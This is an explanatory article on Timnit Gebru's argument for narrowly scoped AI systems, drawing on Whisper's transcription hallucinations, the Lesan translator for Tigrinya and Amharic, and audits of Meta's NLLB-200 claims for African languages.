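# Timnit Gebru's case for well-scoped AI, low-resource languages and African research

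## What is a well-scoped system, and why does Gebru prefer it to one model for everything?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, wants AI to be built as well-scoped systems, each made for a stated task with known kinds of input and output, by or with the people who will use it. Technology companies instead sell single models that write text, answer medical questions, produce computer code and translate between languages. Gebru calls this approach "one model for everything" and thinks it is the wrong way to build AI. Many of her examples come from African languages, especially from Lesan, a small company that works on Tigrinya and Amharic.

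Gebru comes from a family of Eritrean origin in Ethiopia and received her doctorate from Stanford in 2017. She studied bias in face-recognition software at Microsoft, then co-led Google's AI ethics team until Google fired her in December 2020. Accounts of the reason differ. The Stanford Daily's *Utopia for Whom?* (2023) links the firing to her refusal to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. The AI Now Institute (2026), a research group critical of the AI industry, says Google fired her for raising the issue of discrimination in the workplace. In 2021 she founded the independent Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The Swedish foundation Right Livelihood gave her one of its four awards for 2026, crediting her with "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" (*2026 Announcement*, 2026). Her book *Deep Unlearning*,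 part autobiography and part manifesto, is due from Verso on 2 March 2027.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed AI system that could do most or all intellectual tasks, though researchers do not agree on a definition. According to the AI Now Institute, companies such as OpenAI revived the term in the 2010s, first to describe machine intelligence that would rival and then surpass human intelligence, and later for marketing. A low-resource language has little digital text or speech for training AI. Amharic is one, despite having tens of millions of speakers. Gebru's work connects the two ideas because a company that promises a model for everything also promises a model for every language.

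### Testing against a stated use

Gebru's argument starts from ordinary engineering. She told the AI Now Institute in February 2026 that nobody sets out to design one vehicle that carries one person or a hundred, transports helicopters, and travels by land and sea. The designer first picks a use, which determines what the vehicle has to withstand and what counts as passing a test.

A speech recognition system is well-scoped. It turns a recording into a transcript, and anyone who can hear the recording can check the transcript against it. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is not well-scoped, because it can take any kind of input and, as Gebru said, "can produce any kind of output." Testers of such a system have no complete list of cases to sample from and, for many requests, no agreed right answer.

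Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres set out the argument in a 2024 paper for the journal *First Monday*. Jaiswal (2025), in the summary *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which shares the paper's title, quotes its conclusion that the race for AGI has produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe", because nobody can design tests to show what a system for everything should and should not do. By contrast, the maker of a program that looks for tumours in chest scans can report how often it misses one, and can warn hospitals not to use it on children if the training scans came only from adults. The maker can do this only because somebody has defined the task. Gebru and Torres add that builders who collect data on the scale of a general model are less likely to document it, or even to understand what it contains, so they lose another clue to where the model will fail.

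Gebru concludes from this that trying to build AGI is "an inherently unsafe practice", as she told a Stanford audience in 2023. The paper's larger thesis, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* also sets out, is that the drive for AGI has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. The argument about testing does not depend on this thesis.

She also connects scope with responsibility. Fortune (2023) quoted her as saying that the idea that language models might one day think for themselves "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans ...". In an interview with The Markup, she asked people to describe a model's particular capabilities and stop calling it intelligent, because that word helps companies avoid their duty to build safe systems. A stated task makes that duty harder to avoid, because customers or regulators can hold the maker to it.

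### Objections that do not depend on testing

Gebru has other reasons for opposing general models, which would still hold even if somebody solved the testing problem. She says that such models give "subpar tools for many people around the world", a claim researchers can check language by language. Her usual example is Meta's announcement of one model that translates among 200 languages.

Her objection to concentrated power is more about who decides. Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022), a report from the university's AI institute on a lecture she gave there, recounts a story from her last weeks at Google. A new colleague from Morocco tried to alert people at the company to the Moroccan government's use of social media to harass citizens and journalists, but nothing changed. Gebru's point was that Moroccans have no way to influence a company that can shape life in their country. "We have to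 work context by context, community by community," she said. Neither a better general model nor a well-scoped tool with the same owner would address this complaint. That complaint explains her interest in a federation of small language organisations that share data but stay independent.

She also thinks the present approach has narrowed what researchers can imagine. She told the AI Now Institute that she had mixed feelings when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model built with limited resources. It supported her belief that people innovate when they are short of resources, but it was another large language model, and she does not want a cheaper ChatGPT. "Why do we need chatbots?" she asked. DeepSeek is awkward evidence for her because its engineers worked under constraint, as she recommends, and still chose to build a chatbot. Gebru would answer that their imagination, too,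 was "hijacked", and it is hard to see what observation could settle the matter.

### The Whisper example

Her main example of the harm is Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. It covers 99 languages and also translates. Gebru says older recognisers made mistakes but, unlike Whisper, did not make up passages of text, which researchers call hallucinations.

The difference lies in how a program turns sound into words. Many earlier neural recognisers use a method called connectionist temporal classification. The program divides the recording into short frames, assigns each frame a letter or a blank, then merges the repeats and drops the blanks. The text follows the order of the sound, and every piece of it comes from a particular stretch of audio. Silence mostly produces blanks. These programs still make many mistakes. *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a comparison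 of recognisers, describes them as prone to linguistic mistakes, where a word sounds right but makes no sense in its sentence.

Whisper has two parts. An encoder turns the recording into numbers, and a decoder writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole transcript is a product of steps:

P(transcript | audio) = P(token 1 | audio) × P(token 2 | token 1, audio) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2, audio) × …

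Every step after the first depends on both the audio and the text so far. When speech is clear, the audio determines the next token. During a pause or a hum, the audio provides little information, so the next token depends mostly on the earlier words. The decoder then continues the text much as a chatbot would, and each word it invents helps determine the next. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) also identifies this step-by-step generation as amplifying the problem.

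Gebru blames the ambition to make one model do several jobs, and the design partly supports her. A translation does not follow the word order of the original, so a program that translates speech cannot keep a strict alignment between sound and text. *Too Good to Be True* explains that giving up this alignment allows a recogniser to translate. Without the alignment, a recogniser can also write words that match no sound.

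Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *Careless Whisper*. They ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. The recordings came from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Invented text tends to change between runs, so the researchers picked out recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the speaker had said, then checked them by hand. They found invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The method misses any invention that was the same in both transcripts, so the true rate was probably higher.

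The researchers classed 38% of the 312 transcripts with invented text as harmful. Some of these described violence, while others included made-up names, relatives or illnesses, or phrases from online video such as "Thank you for watching!" Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the rest. People with aphasia pause more, and 41% of their recorded time had no detectable speech, compared with 15% in the comparison group. This is consistent with the decoder inventing text to fill gaps in speech.

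The transcript Gebru cites comes from this study, though she misremembers it. In her version, a speaker said that somebody "was wearing a necklace", and Whisper turned this into a man with a "terror knife" who killed people. The speaker was describing a boy about to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed that sentence correctly, then added several invented ones, including the knife and the killings. The actual transcript supports her point at least as well, because a correct opening gives the reader no reason to doubt what follows. She also mentions doctors who use Whisper for patient notes. The people in the study were retelling fairy tales and describing pictures, so its rates do not apply directly to a clinic.

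Koenecke and colleagues ran the same 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI and found no comparable invented text. This supports Gebru's view that speech recognition did not need to develop this problem. But the comparison is lopsided, because Whisper had already failed on these recordings and the other services might have failed on different ones. Whisper also improved after an OpenAI update. When the researchers retested the recordings in December 2023, only 12 of the 187 still produced invented text.

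Whisper still invents text for recordings that contain no speech, where the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3, a later version, produced text for 40.3% of such clips. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found a rate of 86.88% for the same version on different clips, which shows how much the figure depends on the sounds chosen. They cut the rate to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran. The *Calm-Whisper* team removed more than 80% of these inventions without worsening the transcription of real speech.

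Newer speech recognisers also write text over noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of noise files that should have yielded none, and FunASR did so for 29.3%. The researchers' own design did so for 4.5%, on a test set they built themselves. These results complicate Gebru's example, because the products have a well-defined task, automatic speech recognition (ASR), and still make this error. The fault seems to come with the kind of decoder, which both narrow and broad products can use. It also spreads from one product to another. Developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on Whisper's own transcripts, so *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) treats a defect in Whisper as a defect in the models derived from it.

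### How far the testing argument reaches

Researchers got all these figures by testing Whisper against a stated use. The same procedure works for a chatbot. A hospital that wants one to shorten discharge letters can collect old letters, ask doctors to grade the chatbot's summaries, and set a limit on errors. But nobody can repeat this for every use the public will find. Gebru's argument is therefore strong against a company that calls a general model safe without saying for what use, and much weaker against a hospital that tests a chatbot for one task.

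The hospital's result would not stay valid forever, though, because the software changes. Whisper was noticeably different in December 2023 from what it had been in May. It had improved, but the next change might make it worse. A clear task does not guarantee the right test either. The standard score for speech recognition, word error rate, counts wrong words regardless of how they affect the meaning. Koenecke and colleagues give the example of "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", which any reader can recognise as a mistake. An invented quotation of the same length would score no worse, even if it might make the speaker lose their job.

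An alternative to narrowing an AI system is to limit how much depends on it. Engineers of safety-critical systems sometimes surround a part they cannot fully test with simpler components that they can check thoroughly and that take over when something goes wrong. This works less well when the surrounding components need AI too, as in a self-driving car that must recognise other vehicles before it can avoid them.

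A narrow task does not make a system harmless, as Gebru's own research showed. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs whose only task was to classify a face as male or female, and found them far less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Stanford HAI reported in May 2026 that the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in actual use had found that they can produce racial bias. In both cases, having a defined task let researchers measure the unfairness but did not prevent it.

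Gebru thinks a system must be well scoped to be safe, but that some well-scoped systems still should not exist. She told the AI Now Institute that "a lot of bad things" belong to her own field, computer vision, including surveillance and face recognition. In her 2022 lecture, she borrowed a comparison with asbestos, which governments regulated once they knew the damage it did. "If we see something harmful, we should be able to say no," she said.

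Her doubts about what general models can do have held up less well. Speaking to the Stanford students in 2023 about companies that build as if they had one model for everything, she said, "They can't do that." In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. A year later, a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard. The Gemini result shows that a general model can do the work of a specialised system in a setting where graders can check each proof. But Google had given that version extra training on mathematical problems, so the result doesn't show that one model suffices for everything without such training.

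Gebru has kept to her view of the technology. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) quotes her in October on "faulty, unreliable systems", and a month later she told the journalist Gil Duran, in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), that "magical machine gods don't exist". The olympiad results do not refute her remark about unreliability, because a model can be unreliable in open-ended public use and very good at a task whose answers can be reliably checked. Nor do they settle a question she raised in 2023, which was whether anyone should want one model for everything even if companies could build it.

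Some of the people Gebru criticises most also want narrower AI. Among those who fear that AI could end humanity, some propose to block autonomous, general systems that are smarter than people and to build powerful tools for particular purposes instead. They share Gebru's premise that builders cannot predict what a general system will do, but they fear a system so capable that people lose control of it. Gebru considers that fear overblown and useful to AI companies. At a 2023 event, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she called the promised utopia and the threatened apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". Someone worried only about extinction could welcome an excellent drug-design tool that one giant company had trained on data taken without consent, but Gebru could not, because she wants consent for data and less power in the hands of such companies.

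## How does Lesan translate Tigrinya and Amharic, and how good was it?

Gebru's main example of a better way to build AI is Lesan, a small for-profit company in Berlin that translates between Tigrinya, Amharic and English. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, a computer scientist from Tigray in northern Ethiopia, founded it with Adam Beaudoin, according to Shega's *Machine Translation Startup Lesan Is Making Web Content Available in Ethiopian Languages*. Lesan's translation system is well scoped because anyone who reads both the source and target languages can judge the result.

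### Two languages with little text online

About 10 million people speak Tigrinya, mostly in Eritrea and Tigray, according to the research survey *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (Gaim and Park, 2025). Amharic has several times as many speakers. The two languages are related and share the Ge'ez script, in which a character usually stands for a consonant and the vowel after it. Tigrinya uses 249 of these characters. The script has no capital letters to signal names. It also does not mark double consonants, so the Tigrinya words for "he approached" (*qäräbä*) and "he offered" (*qärräbä*) are spelled the same.

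Tigrinya also packs a lot of grammar into single words. The root s-b-r ("break") gives *säbärä* ("he broke"), *yisäbbir* ("he breaks") and *sibur* ("broken"), and prefixes and suffixes multiply the forms. Each form therefore appears less often than an English word would, so a translation program needs more text to learn it.

The web had very little text in Tigrinya or Amharic. In *Lesan*, their paper describing the system, Hadgu, Aregawi and Beaudoin (2021) counted 217 articles in the Tigrinya Wikipedia and 15,009 in the Amharic one. A translation system also needs parallel text, meaning sentences in one language matched with their translations in another. In *Tigrinya Neural Machine Translation with Transfer Learning for Humanitarian Response*, Öktem, Plitt and Tang (2020) assembled about 439,000 such pairs for Tigrinya, but some 400,000 of them came from a single collection of Jehovah's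 Witnesses publications.

Öktem and his co-authors worked for Translators without Borders, a charity that wanted to help refugees arriving in Europe. They reported that no commercial provider supported Tigrinya, so they built their own program to translate it into English for humanitarian work. Rest of World's *AI moderation is no match for hate speech in Ethiopian languages* (2023) credits Lesan with the first general translation service for Tigrinya, as distinct from a specialized program like the charity's.

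### From printed pages to a translator

Lesan used printed sources for text it could not find online. It made arrangements with media companies, libraries and archives that held translated books, or magazines with the same news in two languages. Rest of World reports that Tigrinya-speaking communities helped scan the books and magazines. Lesan also collected news, blogs, and religious and legal pages that were online in both languages.

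To turn scans into text, the team built its own optical character recognition program for the Ge'ez script. Many of the script's characters differ only in a small change that marks the vowel, so confusing two of them can produce a different word. The team corrected the program's output before using it. Software then cleaned both the scanned and online text by deleting duplicates, identifying the language and splitting the text into sentences. Identifying the language takes some care because Amharic and Tigrinya share a script.

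A magazine and its translation do not yet make parallel text, because a translator may merge, move or drop sentences. Lesan's software picked out candidate pairs and scored each one with two translation models, one for each direction. The score uses cross-entropy, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model. For a sentence x and a possible translation y of n tokens, it is

H(y | x) = −(1/n) × [log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)]

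A true translation gets a low value because each of its words is fairly probable given x. The software calculated H(y | x) with one model and H(x | y) with the other, then took a weighted average. Using both directions helps catch bland sentences. "He said so" is fairly probable after almost any source sentence, but nobody could guess the source from it.

Lesan used the matched pairs to train a Transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that chatbots also use. For each word of the translation, the network gives more weight to the relevant words in the source sentence, wherever they appear. This helps with Tigrinya and Amharic, which usually put the verb at the end.

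The team then used back-translation, a way to learn from text that nobody has translated. Suppose a Tigrinya magazine contains a sentence that means "The farmers are waiting for the rain." A first Tigrinya-to-English model turns it into clumsy English, perhaps "Farmers rain they are waiting." The team adds this pair to the training data for the English-to-Tigrinya model, with the clumsy English as the input and the magazine's sentence as the correct output. The model still learns to produce human-written Tigrinya because only the input is clumsy. But if the first model had written "snow" for "rain", the English-to-Tigrinya model would learn a wrong translation.

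Local knowledge mattered most before training, when somebody had to know who published in two languages, persuade them to open their archives, and tell a misread character from a rare word. The methods for the later steps came largely from the companies Lesan competes with. A Microsoft researcher had published a similar matching score, and Facebook researchers had studied back-translation on a large scale. Hadgu and colleagues thank one of the Facebook researchers, Sergey Edunov, for commenting on their system. They trained their models with OpenNMT, a free toolkit.

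Lesan therefore applies big companies' methods to a narrow task, using data those companies had not gathered. Nobody outside Lesan can tell how much the data helped, because Hadgu and colleagues did not report the size of their collection or results for a version trained without the scanned print.

### The 2021 test

The Lesan team had already tested its competitors on Amharic. In *Evaluating Amharic Machine Translation* (2020), the team found that Google Translate did well from Amharic into English, but that both Google and the Russian company Yandex translated poorly into Amharic.

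For the 2021 test, experts chose 20 news stories of one or two paragraphs, on subjects from politics to sport. They scored each translation without knowing which system had produced it. A score of 0 meant that the translation made no sense given the source, and 1 meant that it had a serious problem. A translation that needed a word or two changed got 2, a good one with stylistic flaws got 3, and an accurate and fluent one got 4. The average scores for sentences, with their standard deviations, were as follows.

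| Direction | Lesan | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya to English | 2.78 ± 0.31 | 2.01 ± 0.63 | not tested |
| English to Tigrinya | 2.33 ± 0.63 | 2.32 ± 0.60 | not tested |
| Amharic to English | 2.68 ± 0.41 | 2.13 ± 0.51 | 2.58 ± 0.54 |
| English to Amharic | 3.25 ± 0.38 | 2.57 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 0.30 |
| Tigrinya to Amharic | 1.94 ± 0.50 | 1.60 ± 0.44 | not tested |
| Amharic to Tigrinya | 1.94 ± 0.47 | 1.92 ± 0.43 | not tested |

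Yandex, which the team tested only between Amharic and English, scored below 0.3 in both directions. Scores for whole stories followed the same pattern as those for sentences.

If the standard deviations describe variation across the 20 stories, a rough calculation puts Lesan's lead of 0.77 over Microsoft from Tigrinya to English at about five times its standard error, the amount by which such a difference typically shifts when testers pick other stories. Its lead of 0.27 over Google from English to Amharic is about two and a half times the standard error, which is decent evidence. The lead of 0.10 over Google from Amharic to English is smaller than its standard error, so another 20 stories could easily have reversed it. The leads of 0.01 and 0.02 over Microsoft into Tigrinya are ties.

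Hadgu and colleagues write in their abstract that Lesan outperforms systems "such as Google Translate and Microsoft Translator across all six pairs". Only Microsoft's system was tested in all six directions, while Google's was tested in two because Google Translate did not yet offer Tigrinya. Lesan also ran the test itself. Blind scoring prevents experts from knowingly favouring a system, but it cannot correct for how Lesan recruited them or for a test made up entirely of news, which was also one of Lesan's sources of training text. Lesan did release the evaluation data for others to check.

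Lesan's stated aim was to open the web to people who cannot read it in their own language. In the test, it translated English into Amharic better than any other system, but it only tied with Microsoft on English into Tigrinya, where many of both systems' sentences still needed correction. Its biggest lead was from Tigrinya into English, which mostly helps outsiders. MIT Solve's *Lesan*, the company's profile on a site for social ventures, mentions users who translated local accounts of the war in Tigray into English, and reports more than 90,000 users and 12 million translations in total.

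### Speech, dialects and a new competitor

Google added Tigrinya to its translator in May 2022. Caswell and Bapna (2022) explained the method in *Unlocking Zero-Resource Machine Translation to Support New Languages in Google Translate*. It allowed Google to add languages for which it had no parallel text. The 2021 scores are therefore out of date, and a Tigrinya speaker can't use them to choose a service today.

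Lesan took on more than translating text. In August 2022 it announced a partnership with DAIR on open-source language tools (Amha, 2022, *Machine Translation Startup Lesan Partners with Timinit’s DAIR*). The partners set out to build one program to identify Ethiopian languages and another to detect harmful speech in them. According to his United Nations biography, Hadgu has also built speech recognition for languages of the Horn of Africa.

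Speech matters to Gebru partly because her grandmother spoke only Tigrinya and could not read or write, so even a good text translator would have been of little use to her. Gebru told Navaroli (2025), in the podcast interview *Through to Thriving*, that her grandmother should have had technology that met her needs "as she was". Gebru, Hadgu and their DAIR colleague Alex Hanna have written about what an internet for such elders might look like.

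Lesan also pays people in Tigray for their knowledge of dialects, according to the MacArthur Foundation, which has given DAIR $2.25 million since 2023. The foundation shows a sample translation from English into the Enderta dialect of Tigrinya. Hadgu told the foundation that community members had supplied colloquial speech and dialects, "things you cannot find online". This extends the original idea, since scanned books and magazines contain mostly formal language. It also makes Lesan harder to compare with its competitors, because a test on standard news stories would not measure how well it translates into Enderta.

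### Later tests

Lesan staff took part in a second comparison in 2023, after Google had added Tigrinya. *Error Analysis of Tigrinya* (Abdelkadir, Abadi and Hadgu, 2023) tested Google, Microsoft and Lesan in both directions between Tigrinya and English, using about 800 short passages on culture, business, politics and science. According to the project's poster (Haile, Ali and Teka, *Error Analysis of Tigrinya*), 61.2% of the translations had quality problems, most often mistranslated or missing words. The systems did worse from Tigrinya into English, the direction in which Lesan had a clear lead in 2021.

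These results combine the three systems, so they do not show whether Lesan kept that lead. The project's data may contain the answer. NegasiHaile's *Dataset for Tigrinya-English Machine Translation Evaluation* lists separate scores from 0 to 4 for each system but gives no averages.

In the one outside comparison, *TigQA* (Teklehaymanot, Fazlija and colleagues, 2024), Google Translate made fewer errors than Lesan or tigrinyatranslate.com. The researchers tried all three on 150 English samples and 50 from a Tigrinya textbook, to see whether they could make a Tigrinya reading test by translating an English one. They gave no figures for each system, so the size of Google's lead is unknown. The English samples came from a collection built on Wikipedia, whose language is far from the colloquial speech Lesan has been gathering.

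Google's translation was still poor. In a passage from the textbook, Google translated the Tigrinya term for "climate" as "permanent air" and described the cold, frosty highlands as having "a very hot and sunny climate".

No published test appears to rank Lesan against the translators or general models of 2025 and 2026. Researchers still use its data. Alemayehu, Zahera and Ngonga Ngomo tested Meta's models on Lesan's Amharic dataset in *Error Analysis of Multilingual Language Models in Machine Translation*, but they did not test Lesan's translator.

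### What Gebru says about Lesan

Gebru told Navaroli in June 2025 that Hadgu's work outperforms "any big tech language technology" because he cares about the speakers and knows their context. The evidence supports a smaller claim, that in 2021 Lesan matched or beat the big companies' public translators on a small set of news stories. That result was four years old by the time of the interview, and Google had done better in the only outside test.

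The MacArthur Foundation also writes that Lesan "has been demonstrated to outperform" Google and Microsoft, but it doesn't name a test. In *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Hadgu, Paul Azunre (founder of the Ghanaian company Khaya) and Gebru call big companies' tools "often provably inferior" to local ones, but they compared translation models only for Twi, a Ghanaian language, and did not test Lesan's.

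Her explanation for Lesan's quality is plausible, since people who knew the publishers and could read the script found text that others had missed. She goes further and says a company that adds languages will lower the quality of each, but Öktem and his co-authors found a small effect in the other direction. They trained one model on Tigrinya alone and started another on a mixture of Tigrinya, Amharic and Ge'ez, the old language that gave the script its name, then adapted both to humanitarian text. The model that started with the mixture scored 23.6 on BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a human translation, and the other scored 22.3. This gain of 1.3 points came from 200 test sentences and closely related languages, so it proves little about a model for 200 languages, but it does show that adding languages doesn't always make translation worse.

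Gebru wants "multiple Lesans", each serving a few languages its staff know well. But she said in the AI Now Institute interview that customers told small language companies to come back when they covered more languages. Lesan seems to have felt the same pressure, since it set a goal in its MIT Solve profile of serving 100 million people within a year by adding more African languages. After Meta announced its 200-language model in 2022, Gebru says, some potential investors told companies like Lesan to close.

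## Do the large multilingual models serve African languages as well as their makers say?

In July 2022 Meta released NLLB-200 (for "No Language Left Behind"), a single model that translates among 200 languages. Meta said the model "supports 55 African languages with high-quality results", when widely used translation tools covered fewer than 25. Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru disputed this the following year. They audited Meta's data for Amharic, Tigrinya and Afaan Oromo, another major language of Ethiopia, and the quality of its Twi translations.

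NLLB-200 only translates, so Gebru's objection that nobody can test a general model does not apply to it. The three researchers argue instead that Meta did not check its data or results closely enough in each language to justify the number of languages it claims.

### Where the training text came from

Meta needed parallel text for languages that had hardly any. *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024), the project's peer-reviewed account, explains how Meta's software converted sentences from the public web into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then paired sentences from different languages whose numbers were close. This produced more than 1.1 billion new sentence pairs across 148 languages, too many for anyone to read.

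Hadgu and colleagues checked where the Amharic in the Amharic-English pairs came from. About 7.9 million of the 16 million sentences had a web address. Eight websites supplied 1,577,139 of these, or 19.84%, and none of the eight publishes Amharic written by people. One, hosted in Turkey, has an Amharic page on cable-car ticket prices at a ski resort. The researchers inferred that a program such as Google Translate had produced the text.

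Clumsy Amharic in the training data does less harm when a model learns to translate from it, as in Lesan's back-translation, than when a model learns to write Amharic by imitating it. The researchers did not measure how much the clumsy Amharic affected NLLB-200, which also learned from other data.

Text in the wrong language was a smaller problem. Lesan's language-identification program could not confirm the language of 1.2% of the Amharic sentences, 2% of the Tigrinya and 3.2% of the Afaan Oromo. That still left about 1.37 million Tigrinya sentences, roughly three times as many as Translators without Borders had assembled in 2020.

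### A test written in English

Meta scored the model on FLORES-200, a set of 3,001 sentences translated into every language that NLLB-200 covers. According to *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the project's technical report, the sentences came from English-language Wikimedia sites, about a third each from news, children's non-fiction and travel guides. Professional translators translated them, and each language's translations needed a quality score of at least 90% from separate reviewers.

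The English origin explains why Hadgu and colleagues found so few local names. Their sample includes Trafalgar Square, Harvard Law School and Arthur Guinness, but almost nothing from Ethiopia or Eritrea. A program that got the names of Ethiopian towns wrong would lose hardly any points on this test.

It also changes the meaning of their most striking finding. The researchers had seen annotators at their own companies edit Google Translate's output, and they suspected Meta's translators of doing the same. They put Amharic sentences from FLORES-200 into Google Translate and, in the five examples they print, got exactly the English sentences in the test set. Those English sentences are the originals, so no translator could have copied them from Google.

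The Amharic may still have come from Google, since a program can often reverse its own literal translation. Google might also have trained on the published sentences, or the sentences might be easy, such as "Scientists say the explosion caused by the collision was massive." A more direct check would be to translate the English into Amharic and compare the result with the Amharic in the test.

Meta had already made that kind of check on the previous version of the benchmark, which included Amharic. In *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021) report that they compared the translators' work with the output of public translation engines and found that copying was the most significant problem, even though the guidelines forbade it. If more than 10% of a language's sentences looked copied, the translators had to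 redo them. So the suspicion was reasonable, and some copied sentences may have survived, but five examples are too few to tell how many.

Later reviewers found other faults. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked a native speaker of Asante Twi to check 50 sentences. The speaker judged 27 correct and found no critical errors, but did not know how to translate "season" in its sporting sense. The quality score was 70% by one formula and 94% by another, and Meta had not published the details of its own. The study used only one reader per language, so its results are only a warning of possible problems.

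### What BLEU counts, and the scores for Twi

BLEU compares a program's output with a human reference translation. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it calculates the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. If these shares are p₁ to p₄, the score is

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP penalizes short output. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the output.

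Suppose the reference is "the farmers are waiting for the rain" and the program writes "the farmers are waiting for rain". All six words match, as do four of the five pairs, three of the four triples and two of the three runs of four. The length penalty is e^(1 − 7/6), or about 0.85, so this correct translation scores about 67. "Farmers await the rain" is also correct but scores zero in the basic formula, because it shares no run of three words with the reference. Researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, which makes zeros rare, but BLEU still gives lower scores to good translations that use different words.

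The translation metric BLEU is harsher on languages such as Tigrinya, where one wrong prefix makes a whole word count as wrong. *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* (Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 734 papers, calls BLEU and similar standard metrics inadequate for such languages.

Hadgu and colleagues used BLEU to compare NLLB-200 with Google Translate and Khaya, the Ghanaian translator. NLLB-200 has two settings for Twi, one meant for the Asante dialect and one for Akuapem. Meta labelled them "Akan" and "Twi", although both are dialects of Twi spoken by the Akan people.

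| System | English to Twi, everyday | English to Twi, news | Twi to English, everyday | Twi to English, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaya | 15.2 | 8.47 | 29.7 | 8.30 |
| Google | 15.6 | 8.62 | 28.0 | 18.4 |
| NLLB-200, Asante setting | 1.71 | 6.10 | 6.90 | 10.3 |
| NLLB-200, Akuapem setting | 8.12 | 7.02 | 2.95 | 8.38 |

NLLB-200 did very badly on everyday language. The everyday sentences were mostly in the Asante dialect of Twi, but when translating into Twi, the model scored 1.71 with its Asante setting and 8.12 with its Akuapem setting. A user who chose the matching setting would have got the worse translation.

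Khaya's results in the table are much weaker than the paper's argument suggests. Khaya beat Google in only one of the four comparisons, and on news from Twi into English it came last, behind both settings of NLLB-200. Its best scores came on sentences that Azunre and his colleagues had crowdsourced, a kind of text that Khaya's builders knew well. Every system translated poorly into Twi. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rule of thumb from Google's documentation that a score between 10 and 19 means a reader struggles to get the gist.

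The audit tested a version of NLLB-200 with 600 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The full version has about 55 billion. The researchers chose the small one because Google's translation models were of similar size. This makes the comparison with Google fairer but doesn't show how well Meta's best model would have done. The audit also gives no translation scores for Tigrinya, Amharic or Afaan Oromo. Although it is good evidence that Meta claimed too much, it only weakly supports the view that local systems are better than those of big companies.

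### What investors and customers reportedly said

Gebru and her co-authors say the claim did harm whether or not anyone used the model. Gebru told the AI Now Institute that investors had advised small language companies to close, thinking Facebook had already solved the problem. She also said that people at OpenAI and elsewhere had told the companies that OpenAI would soon put them out of business.

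This is Gebru's account of what Lesan, Ghana NLP and similar organisations told her. Hadgu and Azunre run such organisations, so they were in a position to know, but they also compete with Meta for money and customers. They name no investor and don't say how much money was lost. In their paper's introduction they state as fact that the hype takes resources from small organisations, but in the conclusion they call reduced investment "one potential outcome". DAIR's *Building for the Long Tail* (2024), the announcement of a workshop that Hadgu helped organise, repeats the claim without adding an example.

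The story is plausible, because an investor who cannot read Twi has little evidence beyond the announcement. Google was more candid when it added languages to its translator in 2022. It conceded that their translation quality "still lags far behind" that of larger languages, though Hadgu and colleagues object that it put this near the end of its post.

The customers who wanted more languages had good reason to, because a business that operates in both Ghana and Ethiopia benefits from having one supplier. That benefit would have remained if Meta's announcement had been honest.

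### How languages help and hinder each other

When one model trains on Amharic and Tigrinya together, text in both languages adjusts the same parameters. What the model learns from Amharic about roots, prefixes and verbs that come late in the sentence therefore also helps with Tigrinya, for which Meta had mined less than a tenth as many sentences. A separate Tigrinya model cannot get this benefit, which researchers call transfer.

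Transfer is limited because the languages share a finite number of parameters. This causes interference, where an adjustment that improves the model's Tigrinya can worsen its performance in an unrelated language such as Finnish. A larger model has more parameters to share, but it can also memorise the few sentences it was trained on in a small language and then fail on new ones.

Meta divided parts of NLLB-200 into sub-networks called experts, with a small routing network that sends each piece of text to two of them. Costa-jussà and colleagues found that related languages came to use similar experts in the last layers, where the model produces its translation. To reduce memorising, Meta introduced some small languages late in training and randomly blanked out the experts' output. In this experiment, the two steps raised the average score from the smallest languages into English from 52.5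 to 56.4 on chrF++, a measure that counts shared runs of letters as well as words. But the score for languages with plenty of text fell from 64.0 to 61.4.

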